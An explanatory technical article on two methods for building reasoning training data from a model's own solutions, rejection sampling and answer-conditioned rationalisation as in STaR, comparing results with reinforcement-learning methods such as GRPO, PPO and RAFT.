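# Rejection sampling and answer-conditioned rationalisation: two ways to build reasoning data from a model's own solutions

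## Why models are trained on reasoning that models wrote

Rejection sampling and rationalisation are two ways to produce text for training a language model to reason in writing. Both start from questions whose correct answers the developers already have, and both use a language model to write the reasoning. In rejection sampling, the developers give the model only the question, sample several attempts, and keep those that end in the correct answer. In rationalisation, they also give the model the correct answer and have it write reasoning that leads there. They then train the same model or another one on the resulting text.

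### Sampling and fine-tuning

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it produces the same continuation every time. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so the model can write a different solution each time it is given the same question, and rejection sampling depends on that variety.

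A setting called temperature controls how much variety there is. The model first produces a raw score $u_w$ for each token $w$, and the temperature $\tau$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(u_w/\tau)}{\sum_v \exp(u_v/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$, the toy example has the probabilities above. At 0.5, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has probability 0.95, so sampling is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. Collecting solutions from a model requires an intermediate temperature, because a very low one produces near copies of one solution and a very high one produces nonsense.

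Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. At each position, the model is given the prompt and the correct response so far, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the next token in the training text. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.08 to "that", the loss is $-\ln 0.44 \approx 0.82$ when the text continues with "all" and $-\ln 0.08 \approx 2.53$ when it continues with "that". Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

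For reasoning, the response has two parts. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for the rationale (the written reasoning that comes before the final answer, whether one line or many pages) and $y$ for the answer. Over $N$ examples, a model with weights $\theta$ then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(r_i, y_i \mid x_i)$$

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of this kind of training, that long rationales compel a model to internalise genuine problem-solving instead of surface correlations. That may happen with good data, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The model learns to imitate whatever rationale it gets, because the loss has no term for whether a step in $r$ is true or whether $r$ had anything to do with how its writer arrived at $y$.

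Suppose a problem asks how many pencils there are in two boxes that hold two pencils each. One rationale is "There are 2 boxes with 2 pencils in each, and 2 × 2 = 4." Another adds boxes to pencils: "There are 2 boxes and 2 pencils, and 2 + 2 = 4." It gets the right answer, but for three boxes of four pencils the same method gives 7 instead of 12. A model that finds the answer 4 in its prompt might write a third rationale to fit it: "The boxes have pencils in them, which makes four in all." This contains no arithmetic, and if the prompt had given 5, the model could have written the same sentence with "five" at the end. All three rationales end in 4, and the loss trains the model to reproduce all three.

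### Many answers, little reasoning

Rationales are much scarcer than question–answer pairs. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, call the missing derivations a significant bottleneck. For example, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had 9,741 training questions with answers but only ten worked rationales for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

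Many datasets still contain answers without reasoning, and according to *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), people often use such datasets to adapt finished reasoning models. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents that act in the physical world, had a large pool of queries with only answers. It drew four candidate rationales per query from a version of the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning (training by reward), filtered them, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rationales that remained.

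Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe hand-written training data as slow and costly to produce, and note that using language models to help at each stage is becoming more common. Human-written reasoning can also be less effective for training. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers who had once competed in mathematics to solve 50 hard problems and write down their thinking in great detail. Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on these solutions and solved 5.5% of 256 competition problems on a single attempt. Three rounds of rewriting the solutions to add marked phases, false starts and simpler special cases gave scores between 3.9% and 5.0%. When the same model was instead fine-tuned on 50 solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview,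 a model built to reason at length, it solved 19.3%.

Du and colleagues suspect that the order in which a solution is written matters. People usually write up a solution after they have found it, and state conclusions before the steps that support them, whereas a reasoning model writes down intermediate results as it finds them. If that is right, a careful human solution resembles the fitted sentence about the pencils in one way, because its writer already knew the answer. But the same experiments also show that model authorship alone is not enough. Training on thousands of correct solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, raised the score only to about 12%, roughly that of a larger model without such training. These results also come from one set of 50 problems and one trained model, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions gained nothing even from the QwQ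 solutions.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on model-written rationales, even ones that ended in a wrong answer, could improve reasoning more than fine-tuning on correct human ones. Paraphrasing the human solutions to sound more like the model also helped. A rationale's usefulness therefore seems to depend partly on how close it is to what the model would have written anyway, and not only on whether it is correct.

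### Whose solutions

A model can train on its own solutions. Zelikman and colleagues, for example, had the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J write rationales and then trained GPT-J on the ones they kept. In distillation, one model, the teacher, writes the rationales and another, the student, trains on them. The teacher is usually much larger than the student. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical pairing as DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and students of 3, 7 or 32 billion. Teacher and student can also be copies of the same model, with only the teacher given the answer.

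A stronger teacher solves more problems, but it can write in a style unfamiliar to the student. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), models trained on their own rationales did markedly better than models trained on rationales from the more capable DeepSeek-R1. The paper attributes this to differences in notation, level of abstraction and step size, which make the student learn a new style and a new ability at once.

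By contrast, Du and colleagues found that their student, Qwen2.5-32B, gained a great deal from another model's text. Twenty QwQ solutions were enough to lift it above a non-reasoning model more than twice its size. The models' starting points may explain the difference between the two findings. Qwen2.5-32B was a base model that had not been through this kind of training, and it had little long, exploratory reasoning of its own to sample. *Hint Tuning* worked with models that already reasoned at length, including some previously distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

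### The two methods

In rejection sampling, the model that writes the solutions is given only $x$. The developers sample several solutions, each a rationale followed by an answer, and an automatic check compares each answer with $y$. They discard the solutions whose answers don't match and use the rest as training examples. Eight samples for the pencil problem might include five that multiply, one that adds, and two that give the answer 2. The check would discard those two and keep the other six, including the one that adds, because it compares only the final answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the name comes from statistics, where one draws from a simpler distribution and rejects whatever fails a test when there is no direct way to draw from a complicated one. In the version Lambert describes, the test is a reward model, a network trained to score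 responses, but a direct comparison is enough when the answers are known. A related technique, best-of-N, also samples and scores responses, but it returns the highest-scoring one to the user and doesn't train a model.

In rationalisation, developers give the model $x$ with $y$ as a hint and instruct it to write reasoning that leads from one to the other. They delete the hint from the prompt before training, so the example reads $x$, $r$, $y$, as though the writer had found the answer unaided. They can still check that the rationale ends in $y$. Peng and colleagues call this procedure reverse chain-of-thought generation. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) use the same term in *CoTranslator* and call answering from the question alone forward generation. They point out that a hard question may need many forward attempts before one succeeds, and a fixed budget may run out first, whereas one call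 can be enough when the model is given the answer.

### Predecessors

Both methods have precursors from before language models could write usable rationales. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, paid crowdworkers to explain the answers to CommonsenseQA questions. As in answer-conditioned rationalisation, the workers saw the correct choice before they wrote. They highlighted the words in the question that justified it and wrote a short explanation. Software rejected explanations of fewer than four words, and the researchers sent back those that merely said the answer was the only correct option. The first version of the collection had 7,610 explanations for training questions.

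Rajani and colleagues then trained a small language model to write such explanations in two settings. In the "reasoning" setting, the model received the question and the answer choices; in the "rationalization" setting, it also received the correct answer. The outputs were often identical or differed only in word order, and people who read an explanation without its question picked the right answer 42% of the time in both settings. Giving the "reasoning" explanations to a separate classifier raised its accuracy on held-out questions from 63.8% to 72.6%, but the gain disappeared on a later version of the test, which had five choices instead of three.

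Rejection sampling descends from game-playing programs. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. The method uses a slow "expert", which simulates thousands of continuations before each move, and a fast "apprentice", a neural network that proposes moves without searching. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches those positions for better moves, and the apprentice trains to imitate the expert. The improved apprentice then guides the next search. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without one, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% against the original. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, also trains a network on the results of its own search,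 as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out.

Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration, but they replace the expert with an answer check. In Hex, the expert gets stronger every round and can show the apprentice a better move in any position. The answer check does not improve, and it can only accept or reject solutions that the model has already written.

### Three questions for both methods

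Both methods raise three questions. The first is which problems get a rationale at all. Easy problems like the one about two boxes of pencils do, but a model most needs to learn from the problems it seldom or never solves. The second is whether the steps are sound. Checking the answer can't settle this, because a rationale that wrongly adds 2 and 2 reaches the same 4 as one that multiplies them. The third is whether a model that cannot see the answer can learn from the rationale. A rationale written with the answer in the prompt comes from $p(r \mid x, y)$, but the trained model will have to produce its own from $p(r \mid x)$ on new problems.

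## Rejection sampling: keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

The eight pencil solutions in the previous section all answered one question. A full run of rejection sampling covers thousands of questions, with $k$ sampled solutions to each. After checking the answers, developers usually remove near-duplicates and limit how many solutions each question contributes before fine-tuning. They may then repeat the procedure with solutions sampled from the fine-tuned model, starting the fine-tuning from the base model each time.

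Lambert describes the technique as widely used but poorly documented, with no standard implementation. Published versions differ mostly in the settings of these steps.

### Choosing the settings

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, called the procedure rejection sampling fine-tuning and drew 100 solutions per question at a temperature of 0.7. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used the same temperature but drew 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each coding problem. A larger $k$ gives hard questions more chances of a correct solution and gives easy questions more variety. The cost grows in proportion to $k$, but the variety grows much more slowly. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Yuan and colleagues counted 1.44 different solutions per question at $k = 3$, 2.93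 at $k = 25$ and 5.25 at $k = 100$. (The count at $k = 1$ is 1.17, so it must include the human-written solution that came with each question.)

The answer check depends on the subject. For mathematics, software compares the final number or expression with the known answer. For code, it runs the program on test cases. Yuan and colleagues also recomputed every calculation in Python and discarded solutions with an arithmetic error, even if the final answer was right. This stricter check would still pass the pencil solution that adds 2 and 2, because 2 + 2 = 4 is correct.

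*daVinci-Agency* (2026) tested the effect of filtering when a model trains on its own agent trajectories, which are records of long tasks done with tools. It fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 filtered trajectories and, separately, on 1,181 unfiltered ones. The average score over several benchmarks was 0.421 with the filter and 0.205 without, and the unfiltered data left the model worse than before training. The filter tested for what the paper calls semantic alignment, not for a match with a known answer. *Shape of Thought*, by contrast, found that rationales with wrong answers could still help, so unfiltered text isn't always harmful.

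Many of the solutions that pass are nearly identical. Yuan and colleagues listed the equations in each solution and kept one solution for each distinct list. Solutions that differed only in wording therefore counted as one, but 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 counted as different. Different orders of calculation also counted as different, such as 1 + 2 = 3 followed by 3 + 4 = 7, and 1 + 4 = 5 followed by 2 + 5 = 7. They reasoned that a model trained on only one solution per problem can hardly learn that such orders are interchangeable.

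Easy questions also produce far more correct solutions than hard ones. With 32 samples, a question the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, and one it solves 10% of the time yields about three. Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most ten per problem, which in this example cuts the imbalance from about 9:1 to about 3:1. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about weather, keeps at most two, ranking them by fewest execution errors, then fewest turns, then shortest text.

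The same issue comes up when a reward model scores the responses. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Picking the best response to each prompt gives one training example per prompt, whereas picking the five highest-scoring responses overall gives two examples for one prompt and none for another.

The last choice is which weights to fine-tune. Singh and colleagues restarted from the original pretrained model in every round, so each model before the last was used only to generate the next round's data. An earlier method, ReST, kept training the latest model instead. The two approaches did about equally well on APPS, the set of coding problems used for training, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a different coding test. Repeated training on a few thousand problems fits the weights more and more closely to those problems, and restarting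 limits this.

### Rejection sampling fine-tuning in 2023

Yuan and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose training set has 7,473 questions with human-written solutions. They first fine-tuned several of Meta's LLaMA models on the human solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions per training question from each fine-tuned model, removed duplicates, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the remaining samples and the human solutions together. The accuracy figures below are percentages on the GSM8K test set.

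| Model | Human solutions only | With its own samples added | Correct samples per question | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The four smaller models gained between 4.8 and 6.1 points. The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing, although on average 88.7 of its 100 samples per question were correct. It had already trained on the human solutions to these same questions, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that it had memorised them well enough to keep reproducing them. Its correct samples contained only 2.78 distinct solutions per question, or fewer than two new ones if that figure includes the human solution. At a temperature of 1.0, it wrote slightly fewer correct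 samples (82.4) but more distinct solutions (4.77), though still fewer than the smaller models wrote at 0.7.

Another comparison suggests that distinct solutions matter more than the number of correct ones. When Yuan and colleagues left all the duplicates in, they had ten times as much text, most of it repetition, and training took longer. Accuracy was about the same, and deduplicated data did better for three of the four models they compared.

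They pooled the samples of the four smaller models for more variety and removed duplicates again, which left 12.84 distinct solutions per question. LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% on this pool. That gain came partly from distillation rather than from the model learning from itself, because many of the added solutions came from stronger models. The 33B model reached 57.9% on a pool that also contained its own samples. It could evidently learn from additional solutions but couldn't produce enough of them. Only 6.5% of the solutions in that larger pool came from the 33B model alone, compared with around 15% for each of the others. The pooled data brought no improvement over the human solutions for a 65-billion-parameter model.

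These models are old, so their absolute scores are only of historical interest. The method caught on because it took far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining LLaMA-7B took about 82,000 hours of GPU time (time on the processors used for training), whereas sampling 100 solutions to every question took about ten hours and fine-tuning on a pooled dataset took about nine.

### Repeated rounds: ReST-EM

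Singh and colleagues tested whether the method would work on harder problems and larger models, and whether it needed human solutions. They used Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH, a collection of competition problems with 7,500 training questions, and on the introductory part of APPS, with 2,342. They called their version ReST-EM, after expectation–maximisation, the statistical procedure they derived it from. In the first round, the pretrained model wrote solutions from a prompt containing a few worked examples. They fine-tuned only on model-written solutions that had passed the check. They left out rationalisation because it had produced many more false positives in preliminary experiments.

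On MATH, test accuracy improved by 5.94% for the smaller PaLM 2-S and by 6.34% for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, it improved by 5.6% for PaLM 2-S*, a version for code, and by 6.4% for PaLM 2-L. Singh and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the trend in Yuan's experiments, where the largest model gained least. The differences between the two sizes are small, so a safer conclusion is that the benefit did not shrink with size. A likely reason is that the PaLM models had not first been fine-tuned on human solutions to the same questions, and so had fewer memorised solutions to repeat. Competition problems also leave more room for improvement than grade-school ones.

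Models trained on their own solutions did substantially better than models trained on human-written ones, but that comparison favours the model-written data, which has up to ten solutions per problem while the human data has one. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a narrower test on the roughly 5,000 MATH questions for which they had at least one correct model-written solution. They fine-tuned once on a single human solution per question and once on a single model-written solution picked at random. The model-written solutions still gave better results. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the model-written text is closer to what the model would write anyway, which fits the results from *Shape of Thought*.

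The figure of 5,000 also shows that roughly a third of the training problems contributed nothing, because none of their sampled solutions was correct. Singh and colleagues grouped questions by how often the base model solved them and found the largest improvements on those it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Performance on questions it solved less often also improved, but by less.

PaLM 2-L's solutions were also better training data for PaLM 2-S than the small model's own. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the large model solving more questions. *Hint Tuning* found the reverse for models that already reason at length, for which a change of style did more harm. A stronger teacher therefore seems to help most when the student's own samples leave many questions unsolved.

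Later rounds helped less. On MATH, PaLM 2-L reached 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. To test whether the rounds themselves mattered or only the amount of data, Singh and colleagues drew three times as many solutions from the base model and fine-tuned once. This gave 40.3%, so sampling from an improved model helped slightly. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and accuracy fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems rose linearly with each round, which suggests overfitting. The problem was worse on APPS, which has about a third as many problems as MATH.

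The concern with a narrow training set is that a model gets better at those problems and worse at everything else. The results on other tests were mostly reassuring:

- Training on MATH also raised accuracy on GSM8K.
- On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater, no task showed a major decline. The model trained on MATH did better than the base model when it reasoned in writing first.
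- On a 2023 Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, which the researchers marked by hand, it beat every model in their comparison except GPT-4.

The fine-tuned model's solutions also remained varied. Given several attempts at a problem, it was more likely than the base model to get at least one right, although its advantage was usually largest with a single attempt. When the most common of 64 answers was taken as each model's final answer, the fine-tuned PaLM 2-L scored 48.82% on MATH and the base model 44.02%.

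### What reinforcement learning does with the failures

Rejection sampling throws away every failed solution. Reinforcement learning trains on the failures too, and makes them less likely. For one question with $k$ sampled solutions, both methods move the model's weights in a direction of the form

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r_i, y_i \mid x)$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the change in the weights that makes solution $i$ more probable, and $w_i$ sets how strongly and in which direction to apply it. In rejection sampling, $w_i$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. As *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025), which also replaces the fixed number of samples with a dynamic budget, points out, this makes rejection sampling a special case of REINFORCE, one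 of the oldest reinforcement-learning algorithms. If wrong solutions get a reward of −1 instead of 0, the update also pushes the model away from them.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, compares each solution with the others for the same question. If $R_i$ is the reward of solution $i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}$$

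In the pencil example, six of the eight solutions pass. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets a weight of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight had passed, or all eight had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the question would have no effect on the model's parameters. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network that estimates the expected reward, so it takes more compute to run.

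The methods also usually differ in when they sample. Reinforcement learning keeps drawing new solutions from the model as it changes, while ReST-EM collects a whole dataset from a fixed model before training. This makes rejection sampling simpler to run for very large models, but the training solutions come from an outdated model.

### A comparison with GRPO and PPO

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much wrong solutions contribute to training by comparing reinforcement-learning methods with RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), an online form of rejection sampling. In each iteration of RAFT, the current model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems and then trained on the correct ones, without restarting from the base model. RAFT therefore sampled almost as often as the reinforcement-learning methods, so the comparison mainly tests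 the effect of using wrong solutions. It doesn't test the one-off data collection that Yuan and colleagues used.

The training problems came from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems. The scores below are percentages averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Method | Trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
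| RAFT | correct solutions | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | correct solutions | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | correct and wrong solutions | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | correct and wrong solutions | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | correct and wrong solutions | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | both, from questions with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain RAFT came within 0.2 points of PPO on the Qwen model and one point on the LLaMA model. The model trains for several steps on each batch of solutions, and after the first step it is no longer the same model that wrote them. RAFT++ corrects for this, as PPO and GRPO do, by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clipping this ratio so that no token can dominate the update. RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 behind on the LLaMA model. Training with the ratio but no clipping did worse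 than plain RAFT.

RAFT++ also improved faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed around iteration 100 and GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues connect this to entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Training only on correct solutions reduced entropy quickly, so the model began to write the same few solutions and found fewer new ones. The 33B LLaMA model also produced many correct samples with little variety. A looser upper limit on the clipped ratio kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++ late in training, so part of the remaining gap can be closed without training on incorrect solutions.

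Xiong and colleagues then tested which component of GRPO made it better than REINFORCE. Most of the benefit came from dropping questions to which every sampled solution was wrong. In their version of REINFORCE, a wrong answer has a reward of −1, so four failed attempts at a question push the model away from four solutions and give it no correct one to move towards. They think these updates are noisy and misleading. Dropping the questions with only correct solutions did little by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. Reinforce-Rej, which drops both kinds of question and is otherwise plain REINFORCE, matched GRPO. They ran these component tests only on the LLaMA model and judged them by reward during training.

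Rejection sampling drops questions that the model never solves, since they leave no correct solution to keep. GRPO has no advantage over rejection sampling on these questions, because it learns from failures only on questions where at least one attempt succeeded.

Rejection sampling did less well in experiments on smaller models. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight solutions per problem. GRPO raised the GSM8K accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 41.5% to 50.9%. RAFT lowered it to 14.1%, and the model's responses shrank to almost nothing within the first 20 training steps. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% with RAFT and to 71.0% with GRPO. On Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given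 numbers to reach a target, models trained with RAFT gave an answer with no reasoning, while those trained with GRPO wrote out and revised their steps.

Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable, but their setup may exaggerate the problem of training without it. Their version of RAFT trains on the highest-scoring of eight responses to every prompt, and the score includes 0.1 points for correct formatting. When all eight are wrong, a correctly formatted wrong answer can still enter the training data. A strict answer check would prevent this. A 0.5B model fails often, so training on wrong answers could account for part of its collapse. It explains less of the gap for the 1.5B model, and on present evidence GRPO is the safer choice for very small models trained in this way.

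### Use in current training pipelines

Laboratories often combine rejection sampling with reinforcement learning, which produces a better model to sample from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses rejection sampling twice. The pipeline started from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO without first being fine-tuned on worked solutions. R1-Zero solved difficult problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

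The DeepSeek team collected thousands of prompts and sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero at a temperature of 1.0. They kept the solutions that had a correct answer and a readable format. A computer-algebra program compared mathematical expressions, and rules detected repetition and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model, then rewrote the reasoning in a more natural style and added a clear solution at the end. The team fine-tuned on this small set of rewritten solutions, then applied reinforcement learning again.

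The team then used the resulting model to produce a much larger dataset. It generated several responses to each reasoning prompt, and they kept the correct ones, about 600,000. They also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. These filters are for readability and can discard sound solutions. About 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks brought the total to 804,745. Mathematics accounted for 395,285 examples and code for 211,129, while science and logic had only about 10,000 each. The average mathematics example was about 6,100 tokens long, far longer than a GSM8K solution.

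At this scale, checking answers took considerable work. The team had 7,655 competitive-programming problems whose original tests were not public, so they had a model write programs that generated tests. They threw out tests that known correct programs failed and selected tests that caught known wrong ones. For some reasoning questions that fixed rules could not mark, DeepSeek-V3 compared the response with a reference answer. In the published example of its instructions, both the reasoning and the conclusion must agree with the reference. This is stricter than an ordinary answer check, but it relies on another model's judgement.

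Reports from 2026 describe similar combinations. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* places its round of rejection sampling between two rounds of reinforcement learning, and checks answers with the reward from the first round. The report's reason is that reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning but takes a lot of compute to extend that improvement to a large set of questions.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model for coding and agent tasks, describes using rejection sampling on logic problems with checkable answers and, more generally, to improve the fine-tuning data. For mathematics and science, its developers kept only problems that were challenging for their previous model, GLM-4.7. This avoids training on questions the model can already answer, but correct samples are hardest to obtain for the questions that remain.

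## Rationalisation: writing the reasoning after being told the answer

Rationalisation can produce training data for questions that the model gets wrong on every attempt, where rejection sampling yields none. The best-known version is part of STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" of Zelikman and colleagues, which combines the two methods. The model first attempts every problem unaided, then retries the ones it failed with the correct answer as a hint.

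Zelikman and colleagues added the hints because their training loop stalled without them. Training on its own correct solutions helped the model solve some new problems, which supplied solutions for the next round, but eventually it stopped solving new ones. They took the idea of showing the answer from Rajani and colleagues, but trained the same model that wrote the rationales.

### The STaR loop

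Each round has four steps:

1. The current model reads each problem after a few worked examples, and writes one rationale and one answer by greedy decoding.
2. If the answer is correct, the rationale goes into the training data.
3. If it is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. A rationale that now ends in the correct answer also goes into the training data, without the hint.
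4. The developers fine-tune the original pretrained model on all these rationales and start the next round with the result.

They repeat this until accuracy stops rising. In symbols, let $\hat r_i, \hat y_i$ be the rationale and answer that the model writes from question $x_i$ alone, and $\tilde r_i, \tilde y_i$ the ones it writes with the hint. The training data for the round is the union of two sets:

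$$A = \{(x_i, \hat r_i, y_i) : \hat y_i = y_i\}$$

$$B = \{(x_i, \tilde r_i, y_i) : \hat y_i \neq y_i \text{ and } \tilde y_i = y_i\}$$

The set $A$ is ordinary rejection sampling with one sample per question. In $B$, each example pairs the plain question $x_i$ with a rationale that the model wrote from a prompt containing the answer. Fine-tuning treats both sets the same way.

The hint can be as small as one word added to the correct option. One of the ten worked examples for CommonsenseQA is the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", with five options. The second option is "(b) grocery cart" in the ordinary prompt and "(b) grocery cart (CORRECT)" in the rationalisation prompt. Both prompts give the same rationale, that the answer should be where groceries are before checkout and a cart makes the most sense. The model then gets a new question with one option marked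 in the same way, and imitates the examples by writing a rationale for that option.

For addition, the prompt gives the correct sum first and asks the model to write out the working and repeat the sum at the end. Zelikman and colleagues point out that it isn't always obvious how to give such a hint.

The model can also get worse at using hints. It trains only on prompts without hints, so its rationalisations gradually deteriorate if the developers leave the worked examples out of later rounds. Adding some hinted prompts to the training data prevents this, but the model then learns that the marked option is always right. In one case, it argued for "airport" but answered "train station".

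### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-J, which is tiny and weak by current standards, so the comparisons matter more than the scores.

The simplest task STaR was tested on was adding two numbers of up to five digits each. The model, GPT-J, had to write out each sum column by column, including the carried digits. Before training, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt, and almost none of the longer ones. After one round with hints, it got 32% of two-digit sums right. With hints, it then learned several lengths at once, whereas without them it generally did poorly on each length until it had learned the next shorter one. After 16 rounds, STaR got 89.5% of sums right across all lengths, compared with 76.3% for GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without the working.

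The hinted version also trained for longer in its first round, with 300 steps instead of the usual 40. Zelikman and colleagues couldn't do the same with the unhinted version because it overfitted to one-digit sums, which were nearly all it could solve. Part of the faster progress may therefore come from longer training, which the hints made possible by supplying longer sums.

Addition also suits rationalisation unusually well. Each column depends on the one before, so a model that makes a mistake in the working will usually end with the wrong sum, even though the right one is in its prompt. The answer check can therefore still catch bad working, but it catches much less on a multiple-choice question, where the model can end any paragraph with the marked option.

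The table gives the results on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. All figures are percentages, and "questions used" is the share of training questions that appear in the final round's data.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Questions used | GSM8K accuracy | Questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | – | 3.1 | – |
| Trained on answers only | 60.0 | 100 | 5.8 | 100 |
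| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 69.7 | 10.1 | 25.0 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 86.7 | 10.7 | 28.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR with hints nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was about 30 times larger and trained only on answers. On GSM8K, the hints made almost no difference. The run with hints solved about eight more of the 1,319 test problems, a gain of 0.6 points, and it had ten more rounds of training.

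A weak model may not write a usable rationale even when given the answer. On GSM8K, the hints added only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37, so they could not have helped much. GPT-J failed most of the problems unaided, and evidently failed nearly all of those again when given the answer. Even on CommonsenseQA, the hints produced usable rationales for only about two in five of the questions that the model had got wrong.

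### Whether the hints caused the gain

The 3.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA is not clear evidence that rationales written from the answer are good training data, because the hinted run also trained on about 1,660 more questions. Half of those came from hints, and the model had solved the other half unaided. Sound rationales for that many extra questions might have raised the score just as much, regardless of who wrote them or how.

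The hints are meant to reach more questions, so any gain from the additional data is partly due to them. They may also have helped the model solve the other 830 or so questions unaided. However, the comparison doesn't show whether training on a hinted rationale helps as much as training on an unhinted one for the same question. Testing that would require two runs on the same set of questions, one with hinted rationales and one with unhinted rationales from another source. The number of questions can't fully explain STaR's results, though, since training on the answers to all 9,741 questions gave only 60.0% accuracy.

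The gain from hints also depends on whether the fine-tuning prompts include the worked examples. The runs in the table included them, and hints added 3.7 points. In runs without the examples, hints added 9.0 points, raising STaR's score from 60.9% to 69.9%. Including the examples raised the score without hints by 7.9 points, about twice the 3.7 points that hints then added.

Zelikman and colleagues suggest another reason hinted rationales might help. Greedy decoding finds solutions the model is already confident in, so training on them changes the model little. Hinted rationales come from questions the model got wrong, so they should give a stronger training signal. They could not easily measure this effect, because every round of training restarts from the original model.

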